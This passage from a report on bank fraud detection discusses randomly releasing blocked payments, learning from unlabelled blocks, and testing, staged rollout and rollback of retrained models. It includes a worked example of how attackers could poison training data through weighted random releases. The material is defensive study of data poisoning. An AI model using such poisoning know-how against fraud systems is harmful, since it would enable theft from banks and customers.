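Random release also gives attackers a way to poison the training data. Suppose an attacker sends harmless payments that look suspicious, and the bank blocks all but a random 1% of them. Each payment that gets through has a weight of 100. The attacker would need about 200 attempts on average to get two through, and those two would count as 200 legitimate sessions, more than the 151 needed to end the review in the earlier example. The bank should apply its limit on linked sources after calculating the weights,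 although this can make its estimates less accurate for honest groups that share a source.

The method also harms customers in ways that the €4,800 does not include. Some released payments come from victims' accounts, and the victims may have to dispute a theft that the bank could have prevented. Chien and colleagues similarly warn that randomly approving loans can harm people who then cannot repay them.

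Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, describe a method that approves some cases from groups with little outcome data, while limiting the expected share of wrong approvals. On public income and credit data, it approved more of the people who deserved approval in every group, with a small loss in overall performance. At a bank, however, a fraudster using a new technique would also belong to a group with little outcome data, so favouring unfamiliar cases could help the fraudster.

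A bank can also estimate its mistakes without releasing any blocked payments. Tocker (2022), in *Virtual Control Group*, used statistical matching at Meta to estimate how many blocked transactions were fraudulent, with acceptable errors in several cases. These estimates are likely to be least accurate for blocked payments that don't resemble any the company approved.

### Learning from payments that stay blocked

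Blocked payments lack labels, so the eBay system that Qu and colleagues tested in 2026 uses the company's newest risk score instead. A language model wrote the formula used to calculate the system's rewards for good decisions and penalties for mistakes during training.

The researchers gave the language model 14 pieces of information about each blocked payment, including old and new risk scores. It relied mainly on one new score and the type of customer, and left out the old scores to avoid errors from outdated models. The researchers could see this by reading the formula.

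Over the four-month test, the system's precision by value was 6.83 percentage points higher than that of eBay's production score, averaged over three levels of recall. It was 3.36 points higher than that of a similar system trained only on approved payments. When Qu and colleagues analysed each month separately, the system beat the production score in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the average gain was only about 3.5 points. The gain was probably smaller because the monthly analysis set new thresholds every month, which also helped the production score. A company that adjusts its thresholds often might therefore gain less than 6.83 points.

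Qu and colleagues warn that blocked payments are not a random sample and that the newest score may be wrong about them. If eBay originally blocked a payment because of information that the newest models do not use, the system can carry over the old system's bias. They did not test poisoning, but relying on the newest score is also a weakness if an attacker has already corrupted it, because the system would spread the score's errors to millions of blocked payments. Releasing a small random sample of blocked payments would give the company some true outcomes to check the score against.

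### Checking, releasing and undoing a new model

Before releasing a retrained model, a bank should test it on data that an attacker could not have influenced. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal activity that every new model must classify correctly. The bank could include payments that customers or investigators have confirmed, and detect changes to the dataset with the cryptographic protection that Stokes and England propose. It would also have to add new frauds regularly, since a model can pass an old test and still miss current attacks.

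Poisoning can affect a few targets while barely changing overall accuracy, as in the malware study by Yang and colleagues. The golden dataset therefore needs examples of rare phones, networks and payees, with separate results for each.

Bursztein also suggests running the old and new models on the same live traffic while only the old one makes decisions. Even if both flag almost the same number of payments, the bank should examine the ones on which they disagree. If most of the payments the new model no longer flags involve one phone model and one mobile network, someone may have poisoned the training data for that combination. The bank should also compare the new model with much older versions, because an attacker may have changed each version only slightly.

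Tan and colleagues tested a way to check individual changes at Coinbase. Each week, a language model analyzed past mistakes and suggested rules for borderline payments. A separate program checked the rules against reliable labels. It accepted a blocking rule only if a cautious estimate of the rule's precision was high enough, and it limited how many rules could be added each week.

The cautious estimate matters when there are few examples. If nine of ten payments matching a rule were fraudulent, the rule's measured precision would be 90%, but the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence range would be only about 65%. With 90 frauds out of 100, the lower end would be about 84%. An attacker who poisoned only a handful of labels would therefore have trouble getting a new rule accepted, though one with many labelled payments might still succeed.

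In the replay of past Coinbase payments, the researchers compared their system of checked rules with one in which the language model wrote unrestricted notes about its past mistakes and used them in later decisions. About 5% of the payments were fraudulent. Depending on the language model, the system with notes blocked 14.8% to 41.4% of payments, while the one with checked rules blocked 4.6% to 6.4%. The replay is evidence that checking prevents harmful updates in general, but it contained no deliberate poisoning, so it did not test whether checking stops an attacker.

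A new model that passes its tests can start with a small share of customers. Each customer should stay with the same version, or a fraudster could retry a payment until the weaker model scored it. The bank will quickly notice a sharp rise in false alarms, because customers complain when it blocks their payments. A rise in missed frauds takes longer to notice. If the new model scored 10,000 payments, about ten would be fraudulent at the earlier rate of 0.1%. A fall in recall from 80% to 60% would mean catching six frauds instead of eight, which could easily be chance. Many fraud reports could also take weeks to arrive.

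If the bank finds a problem, it can return to an earlier model, provided it has kept that model's thresholds and feature-calculation software. Bursztein advises companies to prepare ways to delay or stop automated processing while they investigate. Coinbase's rules are easier to undo because the program can remove one rule without replacing the whole model. The researchers had it recheck every rule weekly and retire those that no longer had enough support.

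Returning to an old model does not remove the poisoned sessions from the training data. The bank has to find them, delete them or correct their labels, and train again. *UTrace* (2024) is part of research on tracing a wrong decision back to the data that caused it, and it deals with models that several organisations train together. A bank with good records could also search for every session from the same linked source.

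Customers' stored histories need correcting too. If an impostor's logins have changed a typing profile, or undetected thefts have raised a customer's average payment, the old model will still receive the altered values. The bank needs earlier copies of these profiles and averages, or enough of the original records to recalculate them without the attacker's sessions.
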